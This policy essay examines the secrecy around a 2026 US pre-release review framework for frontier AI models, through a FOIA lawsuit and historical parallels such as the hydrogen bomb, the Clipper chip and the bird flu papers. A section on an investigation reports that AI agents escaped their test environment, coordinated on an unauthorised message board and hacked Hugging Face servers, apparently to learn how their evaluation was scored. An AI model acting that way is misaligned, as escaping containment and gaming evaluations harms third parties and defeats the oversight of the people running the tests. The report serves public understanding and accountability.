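People outside government and the AI companies can learn a lot about how a frontier model behaves, but very little about how federal officials judge it. The clearest evidence comes from *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, a lawsuit over the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, asked only for material it believed to be unclassified. It received 132 pages with almost everything redacted. Officials then withheld all 60 pages they had found for a narrower request.

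### The request and the lawsuit

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. It first asked for the full text of the framework (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It also asked who was taking part in the framework and in GOLD EAGLE, on what terms, and under what legal authority.

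Protect Democracy didn't ask for the NSA's hacking tasks or the threshold, and its *Complaint* (2026) says the group isn't seeking classified information. The complaint points out that the executive order calls the benchmarking process classified but doesn't say the same of the framework. It also quotes a White House official's remark to Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material. A researcher who wants the tasks or the threshold has to hope that the NSA offers them, since Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) reads the order as letting the agency's director decide when to share assessments.

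ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court. By the end of the month, none of the four agencies had produced a record or agreed to expedite the request, and the group sued on 1 September. The ordinary deadline of 20 working days had not quite passed, but the group sued over the agencies' separate legal deadline of ten days to decide whether a request is urgent enough to be handled ahead of others.

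Protect Democracy's main argument for urgency was that Congress would soon vote on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. This law, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, was due to lapse on 30 September. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. In Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the lawyers added that new models were going through the review all the time, so records released a year later would be useless. Their precedents included an earlier suit for the records of the National Security Commission on AI. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September.

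Protect Democracy isn't a neutral observer, since its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies and argues that it hasn't earned the public's trust. The complaint also overstates the government's role by describing officials as deciding which models companies may release. Under the executive order, the developer makes that decision, although the export control on Anthropic in June showed that officials have other ways to stop a release.

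OSTP responded within two weeks of the suit. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, was astonished at the speed but disappointed by the contents, as he describes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The 132 pages were almost entirely grey boxes. About all he could learn from them was that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the correspondence.

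Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that she expected to agree a production schedule with the government very soon. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and The Information described the government's later refusal as coming despite it. If the agreement covered only the timetable, as her comment suggests, the government could comply with it without releasing anything.

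### Thirty records, sixty pages

ONCD refused Protect Democracy's request on behalf of all four agencies in a letter on 30 October. Protect Democracy had by then narrowed the request to the framework's text, the terms companies had received for GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The agencies found 30 records and withheld every page, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of the letter by the news site Bot Mutiny.

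The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, so that the requester can object and a judge can decide who is right.

| Records | Date (2026) | Number | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 1 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 1 | 7 | 5 |
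| Emails and one letter naming trusted partners to AI companies | 25 June to 17 September | 28 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and the agencies cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, whose renewal Protect Democracy had wanted to inform. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. Exemption 5 covers internal advice, and the agencies invoked it for communications with the president, discussion before a decision, and lawyers' advice to their clients.

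Most pages fall under several exemptions at once, so the totals below overlap.

| Reason for withholding | Records | Pages | Pages with no other reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | 29 | 53 | 0 |
| Protected by the information-sharing law | 29 | 53 | 0 |
| Commercially confidential | 28 | 46 | 0 |
| Internal advice | 2 | 14 | 7 |

The government therefore claims that 88 percent of the pages are classified. But declassifying these pages wouldn't require it to release any of them, because it has given at least two other reasons for withholding each one.

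A clearance wouldn't have helped Protect Democracy's lawyers with their request. Information released under the Freedom of Information Act becomes available to everyone, so agencies don't consider whether the requester can be trusted with secrets. Outside the act, an official could choose to show the framework to a cleared professor whose advice the government wanted. Her clearance would remove the classification barrier covered by Exemption 1, but someone would still have to decide that she needed to know and be willing to share internal advice. To show her the emails, the official would also have to respect the companies' confidentiality. Her clearance would make no difference to whether she could see the draft order, which nobody claims is classified.

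### How good are the reasons?

The case for withholding the draft order is the strongest. The draft dates from three days after Trump postponed the planned signing, and it includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. Courts routinely protect such drafts and legal advice, since officials would write more cautiously if they expected their drafts to become public. But the agencies also identified this draft as their record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Without it, anyone who wants to know why the government thinks it can run these programmes can consult only the published order.

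There are also fair reasons to keep the list of partners secret. A thief who wanted a powerful hacking model before its release could use the list to find the organisation with the weakest security. The agencies' stated reason is that the partners come from confidential customer lists, which a developer's rivals would want to see. Neither concern applies to the criteria for choosing partners, and both matter less once a model is on general sale.

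Withholding the framework in full is the hardest decision to justify. Under the act, an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and the agencies found no such part in any of the 60 pages. The White House has already published the order that the framework carries out, including the 30-day limit and the purpose of choosing partners. If any paragraph of the framework repeats those terms, it's hard to see what harm releasing it could do.

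The exemptions claimed for the framework also have weaknesses. The privilege for discussion before a decision generally doesn't cover the final rules an agency adopts, and the White House said in August that the framework was finished. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents, so it may be the government's better argument. The information-sharing law protects what companies tell the government about threats and defences, which doesn't obviously include rules written by officials.

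The claim that the framework is classified is the most surprising, given what the White House official said in August. The official spoke loosely and may have meant only some of the material. Officials may also have classified the document later. President Obama's 2009 order lets them classify a record after someone has asked for it, provided the information hasn't been officially made public and a senior official takes part in the decision on each document.

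The emails are puzzling too, because officials can't lawfully send classified information to people without clearances or over ordinary email. Either the recipients at the AI companies had clearances and a secure network, or the partner names weren't classified when officials sent them. A full list can be classified even if each name on it isn't, which might explain the claim. Bot Mutiny quotes the letter as warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That wording matches none of the official definitions of the three classification levels, so it doesn't clearly show which clearance a reader would need.

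A judge can settle these questions in a way that isn't possible for a refused clearance. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency has to prove that an exemption applies, and the judge may read the records in private. Judges usually defer to officials' predictions about harm to national security, but they defer less on whether a document is a final rule or a customer list. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

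In June Merve Hickok had complained in Tech Policy Press that the executive order left the public no way to get the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom of information requests. The order doesn't suspend the Freedom of Information Act, so Protect Democracy could still file requests. But the group, which has several lawyers, spent almost three months asking for the less sensitive documents and didn't get to read any of the framework.

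It did learn from the index that the framework is only seven pages long and that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials had therefore begun choosing partners before the rules were final. This timing fits two events in June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of partners and OpenAI agreed to give its new models only to partners the government had vetted. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE. The agencies may never have given the companies any in writing, or may have missed them in the search.

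### Reporting and campaigning without the documents

Protect Democracy also gave the court a statement from Justin Hendrix, a journalist who edits Tech Policy Press. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) explains how the secrecy affects the publication. Hendrix wrote that his staff had covered classified programmes before, but never an unclassified set of rules whose details were known to a handful of private companies and not to the public.

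According to Hendrix, reporters can't compare what officials say about the framework with its text, or tell readers which companies are taking part or why the government chose them. When an official declines to answer and gives the framework's confidentiality as the reason, reporters can't check whether that reason is true. About 100 organisations got early access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic restored it in June, but the government didn't publish the annex that named them. People at those organisations could describe what they know, but doing so may break a promise.

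He also wanted to investigate whether the government had favoured its friends and donors when granting access. He said journalists couldn't find out, but he didn't claim there had been any favouritism. Reporters could start on that question with a list of partners and the criteria for choosing them, without knowing anything about the NSA's hacking tasks.

Hendrix's account supports one side of a lawsuit, and his site has published several articles critical of the order. Still, he is describing his own work, and he took no position on what the policy should be. Leaks provide some of the missing information. In August, for example, a contributor to his site wrote that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But leakers choose which details to pass on, and a reporter without the document can't tell what they have left out.

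Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, posted their letter online (ARI, 2026). The signatories, who rarely agree, include the Center for American Progress on the left, Americans for Prosperity on the right, consumer groups, and an association of voice actors. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, and asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

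The signatories made a commercial argument as well as a democratic one. If only the largest developers know the terms, smaller ones can't prepare for a review, and customers may move to companies that already have the government's attention. This argument seems right for a small developer whose model might cross the threshold, but weaker for a company whose models are years behind the frontier, since the review wouldn't apply to it.

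The October letter didn't take up the coalition's compromise. The agencies withheld all seven pages, although they could have released the framework's structure and blacked out the sensitive passages, as OSTP had done with its 132 pages.

### What anyone can test

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can learn about it without depending on the government. They can read the system card, where the developer describes its own safety tests, to compare the scores with those of earlier models, check whether the company followed its published safety policy, and notice which tests are missing. In the GPT-4.5 system card, for example, OpenAI disclosed a gap in its nuclear tests, which it had done without classified information. But the developer chooses what to test and what to publish, and nobody outside the company can rerun a test on a version it never released.

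Academics can also run public benchmarks themselves. If they use an ordinary account, they test the finished product, including its safeguards. That is the right test of what a casual criminal could get from the model, but a poor guide to what somebody could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights.

Open-weight models don't have this problem, because researchers can download one, strip out its safeguards, let it attempt a task as many times as they can afford, and publish everything. If the federal review does leave out these models, the government has chosen not to review the ones that outsiders can study most thoroughly.

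None of this is enough to judge the government's decision on a particular model. Suppose a professor finds that a new model can break into a simulated company network in four attempts out of ten, and publishes her method. Other scientists can repeat the experiment and argue about what it means. But she can't tell whether the NSA's threshold is above or below that level, whether the agency ran the same experiment, or whether it got a different result. If she has found a serious weakness in the official test, she may not realise it, and the officials may not either unless one of them reads her paper.

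### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders can sometimes see much more by negotiating with a developer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident.

All three published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI's 37-page technical report reconstructed the incident, explained why the safeguards had failed, and set out planned changes, including tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring. METR and Redwood analysed about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and done. According to Protect Democracy's summary of their analysis, roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

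METR also studied why the agents broke in, and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers. A developer that only hid the answers better would therefore have left the agents with much the same reason to attack. An investigator who had only Hugging Face's server logs could have traced the break-in but would have struggled to learn why it happened.

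The evaluators needed OpenAI's permission for this work, and presumably had to accept its conditions on confidentiality, but they didn't need clearances. A foreign researcher could take part on the same terms as an American, unless export controls prevented it. If the agents had been working on a classified contract, the evaluators would have needed a sponsor, a clearance and official approval to publish, and it's hard to imagine them finishing in six weeks.

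Protect Democracy told the court that this was how safety research ought to work. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure to be open, because the attack had an outside victim. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. If agents misbehave entirely inside a company's network, there may be no outside victim to report it, and the company can decide whether to disclose it.

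The evaluators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. Readers have to trust that the transcripts included everything important, and METR called its own investigation "brief". The agents' writing is also imperfect evidence, because a model's stated reasons aren't always the real causes of its behaviour. OpenAI brought the evaluators in only after the attack, too late to help prevent it.

The complaint also raises a problem on the government's side, because evaluators trying to prevent a repeat of the attack can't know whether the federal framework tests for this kind of failure, or whether their recommendations duplicate or conflict with it. Since the classified benchmark covers only hacking ability, METR and Redwood may have been studying something it would miss. They could find out from a short public description of what the benchmark covers.

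### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who would work inside AI developers before anything goes wrong. He committed Anthropic to hosting them whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

It is unclear how far either company has carried this out. Attention soon moved to the White House accord of 29 September, in which six companies agreed to audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). At their December meeting with officials, the companies also agreed to announce by the end of the year how they will stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", and to have minimum internal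 standards in place a month later. The milestones CNA reported don't mention embedded evaluators.

An external auditor is no substitute for an evaluator who works inside the company. Auditors usually check whether a company follows its own procedures, and they may visit a few times a year. An evaluator on site could watch a model develop, ask the engineers about a strange result the same afternoon, and suggest a test that no procedure requires. But she would be harder to keep independent, because she would see the same colleagues every day and need their goodwill to do her job.

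An embedded evaluator wouldn't need a clearance for most of this work. Training data, internal tests, unreleased models and incident reports belong to the company, which can show them to anyone who signs a nondisclosure agreement. The terms of that agreement matter more than any government rule, because an evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish may be unable to tell the public anything they learn, much like a scientist with SCI access.

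An outside evaluator would need a clearance to study a model in classified work, such as a military contract or the NNSA's tests of models for nuclear risk. The developer might be able to sponsor her as a consultant on one of its classified contracts, but she would then depend on the company she was evaluating for her access. An agency could sponsor her instead if it wanted her advice. With rare exceptions, neither route would be open to foreign evaluators.

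If such an evaluator had been working at OpenAI in the late summer, she could have watched the company prepare its Astra model for the government's review. She could have seen OpenAI's own hacking scores, and perhaps heard the arguments over whether they were good enough. She could not have seen the NSA's result without a clearance and a need to know, though she might have guessed it from what her colleagues did next.

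## What happened when earlier technologies were debated in secret?

In 1949 a small group of cleared US scientists and officials debated in secret whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and most Americans didn't know the question had come up. Later debates over encryption, missile defence and bird flu were more open. In each of them, people outside the official process found mistakes or helped change the government's plans without publishing the most sensitive details. An early commission on AI met in private until a privacy group sued it.

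### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion. The committee's nine members were scientists and engineers with access to nuclear secrets. Their chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war.

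Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October. They consulted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the AEC's own intelligence staff. None of the eight would endorse giving the Super high priority.

The General Advisory Committee's reasoning in its report (1949) was partly technical. Only exploding a device could show whether a design worked, and that might take many explosions. The members still thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. It would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, with its power limited only by the size of what a plane or ship could carry.

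But their main objections were moral and political. Six members signed an annex arguing that the United States should never build the bomb, because the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They wrote that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used one. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that cheated.

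A clearance gave the committee's members no special authority on questions like these. They knew the most about the weapon, and they didn't want to keep the whole subject secret. They asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement that could explain how destructive the bomb would be, that it had no peaceful use and that its energy came mainly from deuterium, a form of hydrogen. The statement could leave out how to set the bomb off.

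The public heard about the superbomb through a leak, when Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned it on television on 1 November. Newspapers picked up the story later that month. The AEC's members were divided and told President Truman that they couldn't finally settle the question themselves, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman took advice from the secretaries of state and defence and the AEC's chairman. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work would continue on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He didn't mention the committee's objections in his short statement.

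Outsiders contributed very little before President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. A few days after the decision, twelve physicists, including Hans Bethe, publicly asked the government to promise never to use the bomb first. In the spring of 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* burn 3,000 copies of an issue containing an article by Bethe, although he had used information that was already public. Meanwhile, the Soviet government had been getting secrets from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on early ideas for the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos. He confessed to spying in January 1950.

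It isn't clear that an open debate would have changed the decision. In polls after the announcement, most Americans favoured building the bomb. The committee's majority had doubted that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, but the Soviets tested a full-scale one after six, in November 1955. The United States had exploded its first device three years earlier. Defenders of the committee argue that America could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up. An open debate would at least have let people challenge both sides' assumptions before Truman committed the country.

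The AEC later used the committee's secret advice against its chairman, Oppenheimer. It suspended his clearance in December 1953 and held a hearing the following spring. The charges covered his past links with communists, false statements he had made to security officers, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed part of the cross-examination, in which the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, read him the sentence about never producing a superbomb. Oppenheimer agreed that it opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort. Robb had a clearance, but Oppenheimer's own lawyer didn't and had to leave the room when the hearing turned to classified matters.

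The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". On 29 June 1954, a day before the clearance was due to expire, the AEC agreed by four votes to one. Its majority based the decision on his character and associations and denied that it was punishing him for his opinions. Many scientists didn't believe the denial. Whatever the AEC intended, cleared advisers could now see that officials might bring up unwelcome advice years later in a case about trustworthiness.

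In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules. Oppenheimer had died in 1967.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip for encrypting telephone calls and other messages. It was meant to give the public strong encryption while still letting police with legal authority decrypt the messages. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes a dispute that lasted through the 1990s between businesses and consumers who wanted strong protection and an administration that wanted to keep its ability to monitor criminals and spies.

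The chip, called Clipper, scrambled each conversation with a temporary key. It also sent a short block of data, the law enforcement access field, containing a locked copy of that key. Two government agencies each held half of what was needed to unlock that copy. Police who had recorded a call could identify the chip from the access field, get both halves from the agencies, recover the temporary key and listen to the conversation.

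The NSA had designed the cipher, Skipjack, and classified it Secret for two reasons. Anyone who knew how Skipjack worked could build a compatible device without the access field, and the design might reveal methods the NSA used to protect classified messages. But people outside government had to take the cipher's strength on trust, and some suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in it.

To answer them, NIST invited 11 experts to examine Skipjack and report publicly, on the condition that they get a clearance and keep the details secret. Six declined, according to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993), an article in the *San Jose Mercury News*. Some of the five who accepted had ties to the government or the project. One worked at Sandia, a government nuclear weapons laboratory. Another worked for AT&T, which was putting the chip in a telephone device, and he continued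 that work during the review.

The experts spent three days with NSA staff in June 1993, worked separately for a few weeks, and met again for three days in July. They didn't have time to repeat the NSA's evaluation, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year. So they mainly examined the NSA's methods and added some tests of their own. One member ran tests on an NSA supercomputer, using suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who wasn't on the panel.

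*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 28 July 1993) found no significant risk of a shortcut that would break the cipher. Trying every key would also be impractical for decades. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of the standard civilian cipher, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years (24 × 18 months) for an attack on Skipjack to become as cheap as one on the civilian cipher was in 1993.

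The five reviewers' conclusion about Skipjack, which the public couldn't inspect at the time, has held up well. The government published the cipher on 24 June 1998. After a week's work, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had broken a version with three of its 320 simplest operations removed, but not the cipher itself (*Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, 1998). Later work came close to breaking the full version but didn't produce a practical attack.

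NIST had asked the reviewers only about the cipher, though. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival encryption system, complained to Gomes that there were "a million other places" in Clipper where somebody could interfere with messages. The reviewers saw this problem too, and decided to look at the rest of the system, including the access field. Much of it was still being designed, so they put off those findings to a final report, which doesn't appear to have come out.

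### What Matt Blaze found

Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found the flaw in the access field in 1994, without a clearance and with the NSA's help. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how this happened. After NSA staff visited his laboratory to answer questions, he and a colleague asked, half joking, whether they could post a summary online, and the visitors agreed. A week after the summary appeared, the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters and gave him samples of a computer card containing a related chip. The agency asked him to experiment with the card and agreed that he could publish the results.

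Blaze didn't know how Skipjack worked or how the chip constructed the access field, but he could send data to the card and see what it accepted. While most critics were asking whether the government would misuse its access or whether the cipher was sound, he asked what stopped a user from keeping the strong encryption and disabling the government's access. The chip relied on a simple validity check, which a computer could get past by repeated guessing, and the user's messages would then stay secret from everybody, including the police.

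He sent a draft to his contacts at the NSA, who took it well. Someone else passed a copy to *The New York Times*, which put the story at the top of its front page. Some AT&T executives couldn't understand why an employee would publish a flaw in a technology the company was selling, but the managers of Bell Laboratories supported him. Without their support, AT&T could have kept the flaw quiet even though the NSA had agreed to publication.

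On 2 June 1994 the government replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. The statement made three fair points. The flaw didn't help anyone read other people's messages. Blaze himself estimated that exploiting it would take 28 minutes, too long to wait for a telephone call to start. And a criminal could more easily buy a different encryption device. NIST also wrote that government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the access feature, and had accepted this.

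If so, Blaze had made public a weakness that officials already knew about and considered tolerable, in a system they were promoting as a way to preserve wiretaps. Taxpayers and phone companies might have disagreed, but they had to know about the weakness first.

Clipper failed, but Blaze takes little credit because he thinks two other problems would have made it fail anyway. The store of government keys was an obvious target for thieves, and the system required special hardware when software was making encryption almost free. Only AT&T ever made a full product with it, and the government had to promise to buy many units. People had raised both objections soon after the announcement, and neither required secret information.

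The feared effect on policing was also slow to appear. Blaze cites the official wiretap figures for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. The figures don't cover intelligence gathering abroad, and they predate the spread of strong encryption in ordinary messaging apps.

### Thirteen cleared members and three uncleared ones

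In November 1993 Congress asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the national academies of science and engineering, for a broader study covering the whole of encryption policy. The law required the NSA and other defence agencies to cooperate fully. That December, the study's director wrote that all the study's members would have to be cleared for highly sensitive intelligence (Lin, 1993). In the end, 13 of the 16 were cleared.

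The committee's members disagreed about a lot when they started. They included a retired NSA official, a former attorney general and Martin Hellman, as well as people from banking, telecommunications and health care. Nobody with a direct and substantial financial interest in the outcome could serve. The full committee met for 23 days, held public sessions and read nearly a hundred emails from the public. Clearances slowed the committee down. It delivered its report 18 months after its first meeting and 13 months after the last clearance came through, so it worked for about five months while some members were still waiting for clearances.

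The preface to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) discusses an argument that officials often made, "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us." This may be true, but it can't reassure anyone who suspects that the secrets are hiding a bad policy. The committee therefore tried to ask the questions that sceptics would have asked. After the classified briefings, all 13 cleared members concluded that the public could reasonably debate encryption policy using unclassified information, and the committee didn't write a classified annex.

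The National Research Council distinguished general policy from particular cases. An official deciding how to treat a certain country needs to know what its spies are doing, but someone debating encryption policy only needs to know that some countries are friendly and others aren't. The Council wrote that classified material mattered for operations but was "not essential to the big picture".

The public still had to trust the committee about this, and the committee had to trust the agencies, because it couldn't know what they hadn't mentioned. The committee gave two reasons for thinking the agencies had been open. Several members had worked with the agencies on classified matters, and nothing they heard contradicted that experience. The agencies also wanted the committee's support, so they had every reason to show it their strongest evidence.

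The report also gives the argument for secrecy. Bobby Inman, a former head of the NSA, wrote in 1982 that the reasons for protecting a piece of information are often more sensitive than the information itself. The committee gives the example of a bombing in West Berlin that killed an American soldier. Press reports revealed that the United States had read Libyan messages about the attack, and Libya then changed its codes and bought better equipment. Publishing the evidence had helped to win public support, but the United States lost a source of intelligence.

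The National Research Council's *Executive Summary* recommended that the government develop its encryption policy through open public discussion. It opposed any ban on encryption within the United States and recommended relaxing export controls gradually. The administration kept trying to revive government access to keys under other names, but by the end of the decade it had given up and loosened the export rules.

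### Missile defence

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors to protect American cities from a small Chinese attack. The government classified the performance of Sentinel's radars and interceptors, and much of the intelligence about the missiles they had to stop.

The best-known critics, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, knew those secrets from years of advising the government on missile defence. In March 1968 they published an article in *Scientific American* explaining how an attacker could defeat the system. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so an attacker can release many decoys that radar has trouble telling apart from warheads. A nuclear explosion at high altitude could also temporarily blind the radar.

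Any physicist could check these arguments without a clearance, but Bethe and Garwin's classified experience helped them judge which weaknesses were worth writing about. It also made officials' usual reply, that the critics didn't know the facts, much less convincing. But Bethe and Garwin couldn't publish everything they knew, so readers had to trust that nothing omitted would have changed the conclusion.

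People without specialist knowledge joined the debate when the army began choosing missile sites near Chicago, Seattle, Boston and other cities. Many residents didn't want nuclear missiles in the suburbs, and scientists at a government laboratory near Chicago helped organise the opposition there. In March 1969 President Nixon changed the plan so that the system, now called Safeguard, would mostly protect missile silos in thinly populated areas.

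The new plan raised the question of how many American missiles would survive a Soviet attack without a defence, which the public could work through in detail. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist who opposed Safeguard, estimated about a quarter. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who supported it, got about 5 percent using different assumptions about things like how much blast a silo could withstand. A professional society for operations research later reviewed the dispute and mostly criticised the opponents' calculations. Experienced insiders could also make mistakes in public, but other people could find them by reading the calculations.

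In August 1969 an amendment to stop Safeguard failed in the Senate on a 50–50 tie, and Vice President Agnew added a vote against it. Three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. The only Safeguard site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in 1975 and closed within months. The scientists helped bring this about, although it's hard to separate their influence from that of the system's cost, anger about the Vietnam War and the administration's interest in arms control.

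Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973. Garwin had been a member, and he and other advisers had annoyed the White House by publicly opposing missile defence and a supersonic airliner. Unlike Oppenheimer, none of them lost a clearance, but the president no longer had the committee as a source of independent advice.

### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Both teams submitted papers to leading journals. The research wasn't classified, and under a 1985 policy the American government generally doesn't restrict unclassified basic research, so officials could only ask the journals to withhold material.

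The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts who could receive classified briefings. In December 2011 it announced the board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let somebody repeat the work. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments.

Scientists and health officials outside the board objected. Some thought the details would help countries with infected poultry to recognise dangerous mutations. Countries that had supplied virus samples could also reasonably expect to see the results. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American government had hoped to give the missing details to researchers who needed them, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified.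 Export rules made this kind of sharing harder, since they exempt published research but may cover a document sent privately to selected foreigners.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, read revised papers and questioned both scientists. Fouchier explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. Intelligence officials gave the members a classified briefing. The board then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

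The board's stated reasons for changing its mind included security information, the clearer papers and new evidence about the benefits. The public couldn't tell how much weight the security briefing had carried. It evidently didn't settle the matter, because the members had access to the same briefing and still split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained in a letter that soon leaked that the organisers had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. People who hadn't heard the briefing could still evaluate that complaint by looking at the list of speakers.

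Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government to send his revised paper to the journal, and got one in April. Both papers had appeared by the end of June. No known attack has used either paper, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, since such attacks are very rare anyway. The pause in research lasted about a year, and the argument over whether to do such experiments at all has continued since.

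### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Government officials briefed the members, sometimes on classified subjects. The commission met in private, and the public couldn't read its working papers.

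The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked for records and sued in September 2019 when it didn't get them. The commission argued that the Freedom of Information Act didn't apply to it. In December Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it did, because the act covers any establishment in the executive branch and Congress had described the commission as an independent establishment when creating it.

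EPIC also wanted to attend the meetings. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public and publish their papers. The government argued that a body couldn't be an agency under one law and an advisory committee under another. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission was both, and it held its first public meeting the following month. It could still close parts of meetings that dealt with classified matters.

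These rulings opened information that the commission had chosen to keep closed, and nobody at EPIC needed a clearance to benefit. But they came late, and by the time the commission opened its meetings, it had already sent Congress an interim report and a first set of recommendations. It published its final report in March 2021, and there is little sign that public attendance changed its recommendations.

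The 2019 ruling doesn't solve Protect Democracy's problem, because the agencies holding the 2026 testing framework accept that the Freedom of Information Act applies to them and rely on its exemptions. The 2020 ruling doesn't open the meetings where officials design the NSA's benchmark, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover groups made up only of federal employees. The act might apply to the Super Intelligence Force if outsiders such as Condoleezza Rice are full members. But the Director of National Intelligence runs the Force, and the act lets him exempt his office's committees on national security grounds.

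### How AI differs

| Case | Who had the main knowledge | Important difference from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Government laboratories | Companies build AI models and sell them to the public |
| Clipper chip | The NSA, with growing expertise outside | The NSA designed the cipher, but it doesn't design the models it tests |
| Missile defence | The government and its contractors | Physics let outsiders predict how the system would fail; no theory does that for an AI model |
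| Bird flu | Two university teams | The scientists wanted to publish their methods; AI developers often don't |
| National Security Commission on AI | The commission, for its own advice | Federal disclosure laws don't give the public access to a company's files |

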